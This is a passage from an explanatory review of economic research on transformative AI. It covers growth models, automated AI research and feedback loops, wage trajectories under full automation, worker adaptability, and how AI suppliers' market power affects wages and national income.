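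The model also leaves out robots and assumes that other occupations are safe from automation. Wages in those occupations rise by a third in the extreme scenario, which would give firms a strong reason to develop machines for building, cleaning and driving. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they cannot rule out rapid progress in robotics after that. Over a longer period, the workers who gain most in the model could face competition from machines next.

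None of the scenarios includes a government response, such as retraining workers, supporting demand in a slump or restricting AI. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* mentions opposition to data centres and demands for a pause in AI development as possible obstacles. Blocking data centres would slow adoption, but it would also make capital scarcer, which in the model reduces workers' share of any remaining gains.

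Economists outside Anthropic disagree most about whether the extreme scenario is possible at all. Ben Moll, whose work with Rachel and Restrepo supplied the model's treatment of capital, commented on the draft. He and Alex Imas have since dismissed forecasts of double-digit growth within the next decade. Moll lists five conditions for explosive growth, as Nolan reports:

- Automation spreads much faster than it ever has before.
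- People keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap.
- There is enough demand for all the new output.
- No major cyber incident destroys trust and investment.
- AI begins to improve itself through automated research.

Korinek and colleagues assume fast adoption and include any self-improvement only in the saving per task they choose for the extreme scenario. Their elasticity of one half captures part of the problem with spending, but the model leaves out weak demand and cyberattacks. In the model, faster research in general adds very little by 2030, which several reviewers thought too low. Moll suspects that people in the AI industry expect explosive growth because they project what they see there onto the whole economy.

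That suspicion applies to the model, since all five of its creators work for Anthropic and some of its data come from the company's chat records. The estimate that AI affected 14 percent of tasks in mid-2026 is based on what people use Anthropic's assistant Claude for. Outsiders cannot check this estimate, but it hardly affects the results for 2030, because Korinek and colleagues choose the inputs for that year separately. The automation shares matter more. The modest scenario's 50 percent matches how people use Claude's chat service, and the substantial scenario's 75 percent matches how businesses and developers use Claude through their own software.

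The inputs were cautious in one respect. The starting values for the saving per task come from field trials and evidence from leading firms, and they are about a quarter of an estimate that Anthropic had drawn from conversations with Claude. Acemoglu, Restrepo and sixteen other economists commented on the draft, although Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Anthropic published the equations and a tool for running them, so readers can replace the inputs with their own.

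## Growth when AI does research

In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, almost all the extra growth comes from doing existing work more cheaply. Over decades, living standards depend more on new ideas, because every factory can use the same vaccine recipe at once, while only one can use a particular machine. Doubling the factories and their workers with the old recipe doubles output but leaves output per person unchanged, so a better recipe used in all of them raises output per person. If AI could do the research that improves recipes, it might permanently raise the growth rate instead of adding a one-off gain.

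### Why ideas get harder to find

Models of research usually contain an equation of this kind:

growth rate of ideas = ν × R^λ ÷ A^β

R is research effort, ν is a constant, and A is the stock of ideas, which economists measure by productivity. λ equals 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries, and is lower if they duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a constant number of researchers could keep productivity growing at the same rate forever.

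Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that β is about 3.1, and Korinek and colleagues use this figure with a λ of 1. With these values, maintaining the same growth rate after productivity has doubled requires more than eight times as many researchers. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year requires research effort to grow by 3.1 percent a year. If a country permanently doubled its research effort relative to its old path, productivity growth would double at first but gradually fall back to its old rate, leaving productivity about 25 percent higher than it would have been.

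There are two common explanations for why new ideas get harder to find. Researchers may find the easiest ideas first, as people fishing in a pond catch the easiest fish first. Or they may need longer and longer to learn what others already know, so each one masters a smaller part of it. AI could help with this second problem, known as the burden of knowledge, because one system can absorb far more than a person can. But if the good ideas themselves are running out, AI "would not change what is in the pond", as *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) puts it.

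### When growth becomes steady, accelerating or unbounded

Aghion and colleagues treat research, like the work of the insurance office, as a set of tasks, and let machines take over some or all of them. Growth then depends on how many tasks machines do and whether they keep taking over more. The table is based on an elasticity of substitution below one, which means that every task is hard to do without.

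| What machines do | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| A fixed share of research tasks | A one-time gain, after which growth returns to its old rate |
| A constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year | Steady growth at a higher rate |
| All tasks in producing goods, while technology keeps improving | Growth that accelerates without limit but is finite at every date |
| All research tasks, if β is below 1 | Infinite output at a finite date |

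Infinite output is impossible. When a model predicts it, growth in the model has accelerated so sharply that the equations no longer describe the economy. For example, if output first takes four years to double, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into sixteen years.

With an elasticity above one, growth could explode even without AI, because enough equipment could make up for a shortage of researchers. Nothing like this has happened, which is a good reason to assume a lower value. At exactly one, growth can explode while people still do some of the work. If a given percentage rise in the stock of ideas raises output by the same percentage, the condition is

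share of research tasks machines do ÷ share of other tasks people still do > β

The estimate of 3.1 for β makes this condition hard to satisfy. Even if machines did all the research, they would also have to do more than two thirds of the tasks in the rest of the economy. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (revised 2025), similarly find that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but may not be enough to produce one. Automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, because machines could then build more machines.

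Trammell found and corrected an error in Aghion and colleagues' published proof of the partial-automation result. In an annotated copy of the chapter, Chad Jones also links to a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and calls it elegant.

The chapter also considers AI that improves its own intelligence without limit. Output could still grow slowly if physical tasks are essential and greater intelligence does little to improve them. The fastest computer of 2016 did more than 100 billion times as many calculations per second as the Colossus of 1943, but economic growth did not accelerate over that period. Power stations improved far less, partly because the laws of thermodynamics limit their efficiency.

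Weak incentives could also limit growth. If each invention makes the previous one obsolete almost immediately, firms earn little from inventing. They might then stop paying for whatever part of research still needs people, and growth would slow or even end.

### How much the remaining tasks hold back

The first section's formula for combining tasks shows how strong bottlenecks are. With an elasticity of one half, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of each task, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/x over all tasks, where x is the amount of each one.

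Suppose a fraction f of tasks becomes free and unlimited, and the workers who did them move to the others. The free tasks now add nothing to the average of 1/x. The others make up a fraction 1 − f of all tasks, and each gets 1/(1 − f) times as much labour as before. The average is therefore (1 − f) × (1 − f), and output rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f)²

For other elasticities σ below one, the exponent is 1/(1 − σ) instead of 2.

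| Share of tasks that become free | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay put | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.25, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 22 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 464 |

Automating the first tenth of tasks raises output by less than a quarter, even if machines do those tasks infinitely well. Going from 80 to 90 percent of tasks automated multiplies output by four. Much of the gain therefore comes late, and it depends on people being able to move to the remaining work.

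Economists call the remaining tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. According to Korinek and colleagues, Chad Jones and Chris Tonetti (2026) use evidence on how easily capital replaces labour to bound the elasticity between tasks, and they assume a value below one half. At an elasticity of one quarter, shown in the last column of the table, automating 90 percent of tasks multiplies output by about 22 instead of 100.

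The same formula shows how automation can produce steady growth. Suppose machines take over 5 percent of the remaining research tasks every year. With an elasticity of one half, a constant number of researchers then get about 10 percent more done each year, because they concentrate on fewer tasks. Dividing by a β of 3.1 gives productivity growth of a little over 3 percent a year, about three times the rate that Korinek and colleagues assume without AI. This growth lasts as long as the remaining tasks keep shrinking at that pace. If some tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls back.

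### Why breadth matters more than brilliance

Amodei suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* asking how much being smarter helps with a task and what else limits progress. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns these questions into a calculation for a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. How much AI speeds up the laboratory's work depends on the share of tasks AI does, how good it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

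About a third of research spending goes to things other than labour. Jones assumes that machines initially do half of research tasks, and in his main example the elasticity is one half. The table shows how much faster research could go if machines became infinitely good at everything they do.

| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
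| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

These numbers come from the bottleneck formula, with shares of spending in place of shares of tasks. The first row is 1 ÷ (2/3)², because people still account for two thirds of spending. That figure is too high, since it assumes that telescopes and laboratory buildings also become infinitely productive. If AI improves only half of the non-labour tasks, research goes 1.44 times as fast.

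Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold. With an elasticity of one half, AI must take over at least roughly half of the research tasks that people now do to achieve this. If it takes over 60 percent of them, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now, while at 80 percent, about 10 times would be enough. A developer who wants faster science should therefore prefer an AI that is fairly good at most research tasks over one that is brilliant at a few.

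Some research tasks, such as experiments and approvals, are hard to hand over to AI. Suppose a new drug takes four years to design and six years to test. AI that designed drugs instantly would cut development from ten years to six, making it about 1.7 times as fast. Agrawal and colleagues, in their introduction to the TAI volume, also list the time people take to adopt new technology among the limits on innovation. Progress could be far quicker in pure mathematics or software design, where the work is almost all thinking, than in drug development or particle physics.

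Some support for an elasticity of one half comes from a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, which estimated the equivalent parameter in hundreds of scientific and technological fields by comparing teams of different people. Every field showed bottlenecks, and the median was close to one half. But the study measures how well one person can make up for another on a team, and machines may not combine in the same way. Jones also gives an example from his own work. His computer takes a minute to solve a large regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet knowledge of economics has not grown at anything like that rate. This shows that fast calculation alone does not transform a field, but it is weaker evidence about an AI that could also choose the question, find the data and write the paper.

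Even fast progress in several fields might not transform the economy, because slow fields would come to account for most spending. Jones calls this a double bottleneck. A cure for cancer, for example, would raise average lifespan much less than you might expect if progress on heart disease and dementia remained slow. He adds that AI could matter enormously without reaching his threshold. If it raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times today's level instead of about 15 times.

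### Two models that disagree

Two 2026 studies co-written by Korinek reach almost opposite conclusions about research. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, faster research leaves the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent higher by 2030 than it would have been without AI, even in the extreme scenario. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a simple simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

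The small number in the scenario model is easy to reproduce. The country spends a preset share of GDP on research, so research effort rises only as much as GDP does, by about a third in 2030 in the extreme scenario. Ideas grow at 1.67 percent a year without AI, so 10 percent more research effort for three and a half years would leave the stock of ideas about 0.6 percent larger. Keeping research at its 2030 level in the extreme scenario would eventually raise the stock by 10 percent, but only after decades.

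Davidson and colleagues model a network of research fields in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. For example, better software could help engineers design chips, and better chips could run more AI researchers. They call this the technological feedback loop. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In their simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors.

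In a simplified example of the software loop, the number of chips is fixed, AI does all the research on AI software, and each doubling of the software's efficiency lets the chips run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes three quarters as long, and progress explodes. If each doubling needs three times as much research, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary by the team that built the model, also explains that the outcome depends on whether returns are increasing or decreasing.

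The two models differ mainly in whether AI's research makes AI itself better at research. Davidson and colleagues assume that it does. In Korinek and colleagues' scenario model, new ideas make people more productive but do not automate any of their tasks, and AI's abilities follow a preset path. The scenario model therefore cannot produce an explosion under any inputs, and Korinek and colleagues describe its research effects as likely a lower bound. Differences in the period covered explain much less, since six years is not far beyond 2030.

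The model behind the 0.6 percent leaves out the mechanism that would cause an intelligence explosion, so the figure is not evidence against one. It does show that spending more on research as the economy grows would make little difference by 2030. The six-year singularity, in turn, assumes that software research is already fully automated, which is the hardest part to achieve. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. This fits the earlier example, in which machines took over 5 percent of the remaining research tasks each year and growth was steady. If better AI raised that figure to 10 and then 20 percent, growth would accelerate. But if people still had to do one important task, the acceleration would stop.

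Computing power may be such a bottleneck because, although AI researchers can think faster, testing a new training method still takes time on chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself.

| Feedback loop | Chance that it is enough alone |
|---|---|
| AI improves software | 50% |
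| AI also improves chip technology | 65% |
| AI also increases chip production | 80% |

These are judgments about what would happen after AI research is fully automated. The loops involving chips would also be slower, because companies have to build factories and equipment before they can use better designs or make more chips.

### What AI can already do in AI research

AI already does much of the engineering in AI research. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, argues that AI can now automate a major component of the research, since it writes code and increasingly tests it. He cites estimates by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person.

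| Year | Model | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

This is very fast progress, but a long task does not necessarily require originality, and a laboratory could not rely on a system that fails half the time unless someone checked its work. Clark also works for Anthropic.

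Some AI systems have improved on the best human work where success is easy to measure. According to *An Apple Picking Model for AI R&D*, one system made code used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, more than 15 percent faster than the best human version. The engineers who had set the problem said the AI used a similar strategy to the best people but executed it better. AI has also contributed to four recent records in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Muon, a training method that people developed in 2024 through original mathematical research, had cut the time in that contest by 21 percent. These examples suggest that AI can find improvements close to existing methods before it can invent very different ones.

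*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article in the *AI as Normal Technology* newsletter, reports on a 2026 test of the harder part, open-ended research. AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing time to work on the main questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and those authors may have preferred their own approach, though they knew the questions better than almost any outside reviewer could.

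This result is evidence against the view that AI has already automated AI research, but it is compatible with a large speed-up. If engineering were half of all AI research and AI did it at no cost, the bottleneck formula implies that researchers could together achieve up to four times as much by moving to the other half. The simulation by Davidson and colleagues would still not apply, because it requires AI to do the other half too.

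Nobody yet has a reliable figure for how much of AI research is engineering. Jones notes that in 2025 the best AI system could complete 21 percent of the 8,316 graded steps in replicating twenty machine-learning papers. Replication, however, leaves out choosing what to study. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is broader. It divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgments, but repeating them over time would show whether AI is spreading across research tasks or only improving at the ones it already does.

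Google DeepMind has set thresholds for how far its models automate or accelerate AI research, and it reports that Gemini 4 Argon has not reached them. In October 2026 the forecasting site FutureSearch estimated about a 30 percent chance that the company will report crossing one by the end of 2027.

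## Wages in the long run if machines can do all work

An economy can grow quickly while wages fall. In the 2019 volume, Korinek and Stiglitz examined the extreme case of machines that do exactly the same work as people. They described two ways this could increase inequality. First, inventors would earn a surplus from the machines. Second, wages would fall, while the owners of resources that both workers and machines need, such as land, would earn more.

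Suppose 100 farm workers on 100 fields grow 100 tonnes of grain, and half goes to the workers and half to the landowners. Then 300 robots, each as productive as a person, join them. If output is proportional to the square root of fields times workers, the harvest doubles to 200 tonnes, but pay per worker halves from 0.5 tonnes to 0.25. The human workers now get 25 tonnes, the robots' owners 75 and the landowners 100. The human workers have lost 25 tonnes and the landowners have gained 50, so the landowners could compensate them in full and still be 25 tonnes better off.

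Korinek and Stiglitz concluded that compensating workers is feasible under plausible conditions, because a government can tax a windfall such as higher land rent without reducing the amount of land. Taxing the inventors' surplus is riskier, since it may discourage invention. Without compensation, the workers are worse off even though the economy is twice as rich. But if farmers could clear another 300 fields, wages would return to 0.5 tonnes without compensation. Wages therefore depend on whether the things people work with can multiply as fast as the machines that replace workers.

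### Why wages can rise for years and then fall

Korinek and Suh (2024) model this race in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They divide work into tiny, unchanging tasks, such as noticing that a student looks confused, and rank them by how much computing a machine needs for each. People and machines are equally good at every task below a certain frontier, and only people can do the tasks above it. The frontier moves up the ranking as computing improves. In this model, a new job such as writing prompts for AI only recombines old tasks, so new kinds of jobs don't protect workers the way they can in Acemoglu and Restrepo's work.

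The table applies their equations to an economy with nine machines per worker and an elasticity of substitution of one half. It shows output and wages as multiples of their levels without automation.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
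| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

At first, automation puts idle machines to use, and output rises so much that the remaining human tasks become more valuable. But automation also crowds people into fewer tasks, and once machines can do more than about 68 percent of tasks, this second effect is stronger and wages fall. At 90 percent, people are no longer scarcer than machines, and a worker earns the same as a machine. The share at which this happens depends only on the number of machines per worker, while the elasticity of substitution between tasks affects how far wages fall before then. With ten machines per worker and an elasticity of 0.2 instead, Korinek and Suh find that wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks and then drop by about 85 percent. Rising wages early in automation are therefore poor evidence that wages will keep rising.

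More machines can postpone the fall in wages. Doubling their number when they can do 90 percent of tasks would raise the wage in the table from 1 to 3.3. Once they can do every task, doubling their number does not raise wages, because no task still needs a person.

This gives the condition that decides the long run. If the list of tasks has an end, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If the list is endless, wages keep growing as long as the stock of machines grows faster than the share of tasks left to people shrinks. In the model, the long-run growth rate of machines is

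(A − δ − ρ) ÷ η

A is a machine's yearly output as a share of its cost, once machines do almost everything. δ is the rate at which machines wear out, ρ measures people's impatience, and η measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. With Korinek and Suh's values, (A − δ − ρ) ÷ η is (0.5 − 0.1 − 0.04) ÷ 2, or 18 percent a year.

| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run wage growth |
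|---|---|
| Up to 9% | Twice that share, so faster automation helps workers |
| 9% to 18% | Positive, but lower the faster automation goes |
| Over 18% | None, after a fall to what a machine earns |

In the middle range, wages grow more slowly than output, so the labour share goes to zero even though workers get richer. (The March 2024 draft gives a labour share of one for this case, which its own growth rates contradict.)

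The 18 percent figure is optimistic for workers because it assumes that $100 of machines produces $50 of output a year, which lets investors add machines very quickly. With $20 of output instead, the same formula implies that wages would collapse if machines took over more than 3 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the mildest, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages grow by about 2 percent, much as they have in rich countries. Two others use Geoffrey Hinton's guess, from May 2023, that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. In both, wages collapse before machines can do everything, and in the faster one this happens after only about three years. In the fourth, AI quickly takes over a large block of tasks but leaves a long list of harder ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, when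 investors have built enough machines to make labor scarce again, so a collapse in wages would not prove that human work had ended.

Even after a permanent collapse, wages could grow if machines also did research, because better technology would raise a machine's earnings and therefore a person's wages. In a version of the model where workers differ in the most complex task they can handle, a shrinking group at the top may earn more and more while everyone else's wages fall to the level of a machine's earnings.

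### When a wage equals a computing bill

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what an economy looks like after this process has finished. Restrepo, who has advised Anthropic on economics since May 2025, assumes that machines can do any work with a finite amount of computing and that computing power grows without limit. In *Discussion*, their published comment on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) commend this economic definition of AGI for making rigorous debate possible.

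The argument depends on a distinction between what Agrawal and colleagues call essential and accessory work, and Restrepo's draft calls "bottleneck" and "supplementary" work. Work is essential if, without more of it, the economy would eventually stop growing or the work's price would rise without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Work is accessory if neither would happen. Crafts, hospitality and customer support may be accessory, and Restrepo suspects that academic economics is too.

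Machines eventually do all essential work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If only people could repair power lines, for example, a fixed number of repairers would hold back an economy with ever more computing, and their pay would rise until machines became the cheaper choice. Some economists would object that people can always specialise in what they do relatively best, as small countries do in trade. Restrepo replies that a very large country trading with a small one may produce both goods itself, and its costs then set the prices. People would still have work, but the cost of computing would determine what it paid:

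wage = price of computing × computing needed to do the same work

The formula applies to the task in which a worker saves the most computing, because that task pays the most. Restrepo gives no dollar figures, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a machine needs 20 hours on one chip to do what an accountant does in an hour, and an hour on a chip costs $2. No client will then pay the accountant more than $40 an hour. Machines also make everything the accountant buys, and a basket of goods takes 10 chip-hours to make.

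| | At first | Cheaper chips | Better accounting software | Better software for all work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a chip-hour | $2 | $0.50 | $2 | $2 |
| Chip-hours to replace an hour of accounting | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Chip-hours to make a basket of goods | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Accountant's hourly wage | $40 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Price of a basket | $20 | $5 | $20 | $5 |
| Baskets an hour's wage buys | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

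The wage falls to $10 in all three cases, but the accountant is worse off only in the case where software improves faster at accounting than at making what the accountant buys. Cheaper chips lower prices as much as they lower pay. The example assumes that computing is the entire cost of what the accountant buys. Rent would not fall with the price of chips, so a real accountant would lose something in every case.

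The same example shows how the labour share can approach zero while wages stay the same. A thousand such accountants do the work of 20,000 chips. They earn half of all income if the economy has 20,000 chips and 1 percent if it has 1.98 million, but an hour's pay buys two baskets in both cases.

Restrepo's own figures suggest that this could take 16 to 23 years if computing capacity doubles every year. The human brain may perform the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, and a 2023 estimate put the capacity of all computers at about 10²¹, or 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Matching eight billion people would take 80,000 to 8 million times as much. But software might replace most jobs with much less computing, because some tasks that take a person a lot of brainpower, such as multiplying two numbers, require almost no computing.

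People can keep doing accessory work permanently, but the ceiling on wages still applies. If the computing needed to replace a potter would cost $100 an hour, and there are so many potters that they earn only $15, pottery won't be automated because the potters' low wages make them cheaper than the computing.

### Would workers as a group be worse off?

Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce what they used to and earn their old wages. Korinek and Suh, by contrast, find that wages collapse.

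The two results measure wages against different baselines. The economy before AGI in Restrepo's proof has no computing at all, so workers in the zone need only each other. In the earlier table, wages also never fall below 1, their level without automation. They collapse from 4.3, which people earned by working alongside machines that could not yet replace them. Today's workers also depend on equipment, buildings and land. Anyone setting up a zone without AGI would have to outbid AI companies for them, and Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if other resources are scarce. The guarantee therefore offers little protection to someone whose current wage depends on a modern economy.

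It also doesn't describe what happens to individual workers. If accountants earn $60 because no software can yet do their work, and software arrives that can do it for $40, their wage drops by a third at once. Restrepo expects such sudden losses if the methods for automating work arrive when computing is already plentiful. If computing is scarce instead, firms automate each task only when it becomes worthwhile, and total wages rise smoothly throughout. Sudden losses look more likely for office work. Google's agents used only $917 of computing to build an operating system, which suggests that once AI can do a job, it is often far cheaper than a person.

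### What could keep human work valuable

Wages can keep growing after machines become able to do all work if society reserves enough jobs for humans. People may prefer a human priest or judge, for example, even when a machine could do the job. Korinek and Suh, following earlier work by Korinek and Juelfs, call these "nostalgic jobs". They also explain why the preference might fade. Human judges would be hard to defend if machines were demonstrably fairer, and a robot priest might become impossible to tell from a human one.

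Restrepo assumes that enough computing can make up for the lack of a human touch. A therapy system that is always available and knows the patient perfectly might do so, though it could need an enormous amount of computing. On this view, the preference for humans raises the ceiling on a therapist's wage but does not remove it. This is plausible for medical care, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for a wedding speech or a football match, where people are partly paying for a human to do it. If people always spent a tenth of their income on such things, workers would get at least a tenth of national income, and their pay would rise with the economy forever. If people spent a fixed sum however rich they became, labour's share of income would still fall towards zero. Neither model includes an estimate of which spending pattern is more realistic.

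Legal requirements can have the same effect as preferences, and a government can choose them. Korinek and Suh calculate what would happen if a government slowed automation to the pace that is best for wages. With their numbers, that pace is 9 percent of the remaining tasks a year. In their 20-year scenario, the government would not need to intervene until year 14, and wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing. The country would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all the output it could have had. At that point it would be far better off automating everything and sharing the proceeds, provided that workers could trust the government to keep sharing them.

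Physical work protects wages temporarily rather than permanently. Both models treat it as work that machines can eventually do with enough resources, which for Restrepo include energy as well as computing. If replacing a plumber for an hour cost $10 for computing and $40 for a robot and its power, free computing would lower the ceiling on the plumber's hourly wage only from $50 to $40. The ceiling would fall further once machines could build cheaper robots.

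Korinek and Suh find that a scarcity of land, minerals and energy hurts workers, even though it makes machines more expensive. They add a fixed resource that earns 10 percent of income to their mildest scenario, in which wages otherwise grow forever. With this change, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years people are no longer scarcer than machines. The shortage eventually makes additional machines unprofitable, so their number stops growing while automation continues. Restrepo is less worried, because AGI should help expand the supply of energy and usable land. He adds that wages and income from land would still rise combined, but this helps only people who own land, as in the farm example.

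| | Korinek and Suh | Restrepo |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for people | Can keep wages growing | Raises the ceiling on wages |
| Legal requirements | Can keep wages growing | Left out |
| Physical tasks | Tasks that need more computing | Tasks that need computing and energy |
| Scarce land and energy | Eventually stop wage growth | Discussed, but outside the main model |

### Which American workers could adapt

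Well before machines can do everything, some people will have to change jobs, and it will be much harder for some than for others. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, built an index of how well the workers in each US occupation could cope with losing their jobs. It gives equal weight to four things:

- the typical worker's savings, leaving out homes, cars and businesses and subtracting unsecured debts
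- how similar the job's skills are to those of other jobs, especially large and growing ones
- how densely populated the places are where its workers live
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

Manning and Aguirre then compared the index with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of how much of each job language models could speed up. Exposed workers were better able to adapt than average, mainly because they have more savings. According to the published chapter's abstract, 34.7 million people work in the most exposed quarter of jobs. Of these workers, 23.9 million have above-average capacity to adapt, while 3.3 million, or 2.5 percent of all workers studied, are in the bottom quarter for adaptability.

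Earlier counts of this last group were much higher, at 6.1 million in the Manning and Aguirre working paper of January 2026 and 7.2 million in the editors' introduction to the volume. Such counts are fragile partly because they include or exclude whole occupations. In the working paper, the 2.5 million general office clerks scored 22 out of 100, just below the cut-off of 25, so a slight change in method could remove them all from the count.

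The types of jobs that are vulnerable are more certain than the number of vulnerable workers. In both the working paper and the chapter, these workers are mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. In the working paper, 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants score 14, while marketing managers, who are about equally exposed, score 100. The vulnerable share is highest in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. But the share ranges only from 2.4 to 6.9 percent across 927 urban areas, so a policy aimed at a few towns would miss most of these workers.

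The index is based on evidence from past job losses, when most of the economy was functioning normally. Manning and Aguirre warn that if many clerks moved into child care, they could make that job less secure too. If machines could do nearly all work, transferable skills would be worth little because there would be few jobs to transfer to. Being older might even become an advantage, since a 60-year-old with a pension has fewer years of wages to lose than a 25-year-old. Savings would be the most likely of the index's four parts to keep their value.

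## Market power, AI agents and who makes economic decisions

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, show how expensive AI can hurt wages, even though a higher AI price raises the most a worker can earn in a job that AI can do. They treat AI as an input that a country imports and ask what happens when the supplier can set the price.

A supplier may have market power because a leading AI model costs a lot to develop and comparatively little to run for one more customer, which favours a few large companies. NVIDIA also dominates advanced chips, and the owners of phone operating systems and office software control much of the access to customers. A monopoly at any one of these stages can make the final product expensive.

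### A country that imports AI

In the model, AI takes over all the work of one group in one sector. These workers move to the rest of the economy, where each extra worker adds less output than the one before. The example here is invented and has only one kind of worker.

A small country has 400 workers: 100 grow food and 300 do office work. Each earns $100 a day, and an office job takes one worker one day, so it costs $100. Households spend 40 percent of their income on food and 60 percent on office work. With four times as many workers, farms would grow only twice as much food, and each farm worker's pay would halve.

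A foreign company now offers AI that can do any of the office jobs. The 300 office workers move to the farms, and the country pays for the AI by exporting food at a fixed world price. (In the September 2025 draft both sectors sell only at home, which leaves it unclear how the country pays.)

| | Before AI | AI at $10 a job | AI at $40 a job | AI at $50 a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily wage | $100 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
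| What a day's wage buys, compared with before | 100% | 199% | 87% | 76% |
| What the whole country's income buys, compared with before | 100% | 318% | 139% | 121% |

Suppose it costs an AI supplier $40 to do a job. If competition keeps the price at $40, workers are 13 percent worse off than before AI. A monopolist would raise the price to $50, leaving them 24 percent worse off. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm", because workers lose once when AI takes their jobs and again when its price rises. The monopolist stops at $50 because above that price businesses would rehire workers at their new, lower wage.

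If a job costs the supplier only $10, competition would double what a wage buys, while a monopoly would still cut it by 24 percent. Competition therefore matters more as AI gets cheaper to run.

The country as a whole gains in every column, but most of the gain goes to landowners. In the full model, even the country as a whole can lose. The supplier charges each business a fixed access fee as well as a usage fee for each job. Every business sells a slightly different product and pays a domestic licence fee, which the government returns to households. Written in terms of the number of businesses, the effect on the country is

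real income after ÷ real income before = (old unit cost ÷ new unit cost)^α × (new number of businesses ÷ old number)^(α/(σ − 1)) × (new money income ÷ old money income)

Suppose the sector using AI receives 60 percent of spending (α = 0.6), the elasticity of substitution between the products of different businesses is 3 (σ = 3), the access fee equals the licence fee, and displaced workers earn as much in their new jobs as in their old ones. Businesses will use AI if it cuts their unit cost, including the usage fee, by at least 29 percent. If the supplier sets the usage fee so that the saving is exactly 29 percent, the number of businesses falls by 56 percent, because each has to cover twice the fixed cost. Money income falls by 11 percent, because half of the fixed fees now go abroad. Combining the effects of lower prices, fewer businesses and lower money income gives 1.231 × 0.784 × 0.889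 = 0.858, so the country is 14 percent poorer although nobody's wage has changed. Each business still adopts AI, because none of them takes the effect on national income into account.

Capping one fee does little good, because the supplier can raise the other. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that governments may need to regulate both fees and also make displaced workers more productive elsewhere, for example by expanding health care and education. They acknowledge that monopoly profits reward companies for developing AI, so strict limits could slow progress.

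The second harm isn't certain, even in their model. Displaced clerks might become care assistants who work alongside nurses. If more expensive AI made offices employ fewer nurses, more nurses would return to clinics and need assistants, whose pay could rise. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) find that an AI company concerned about stable employment should at first charge more than the most profitable price. In Athey and Scott Morton's main model, a slightly higher price brings back no jobs because all businesses make the same choice about whether to automate. Real businesses differ, so some would probably switch back to human workers.

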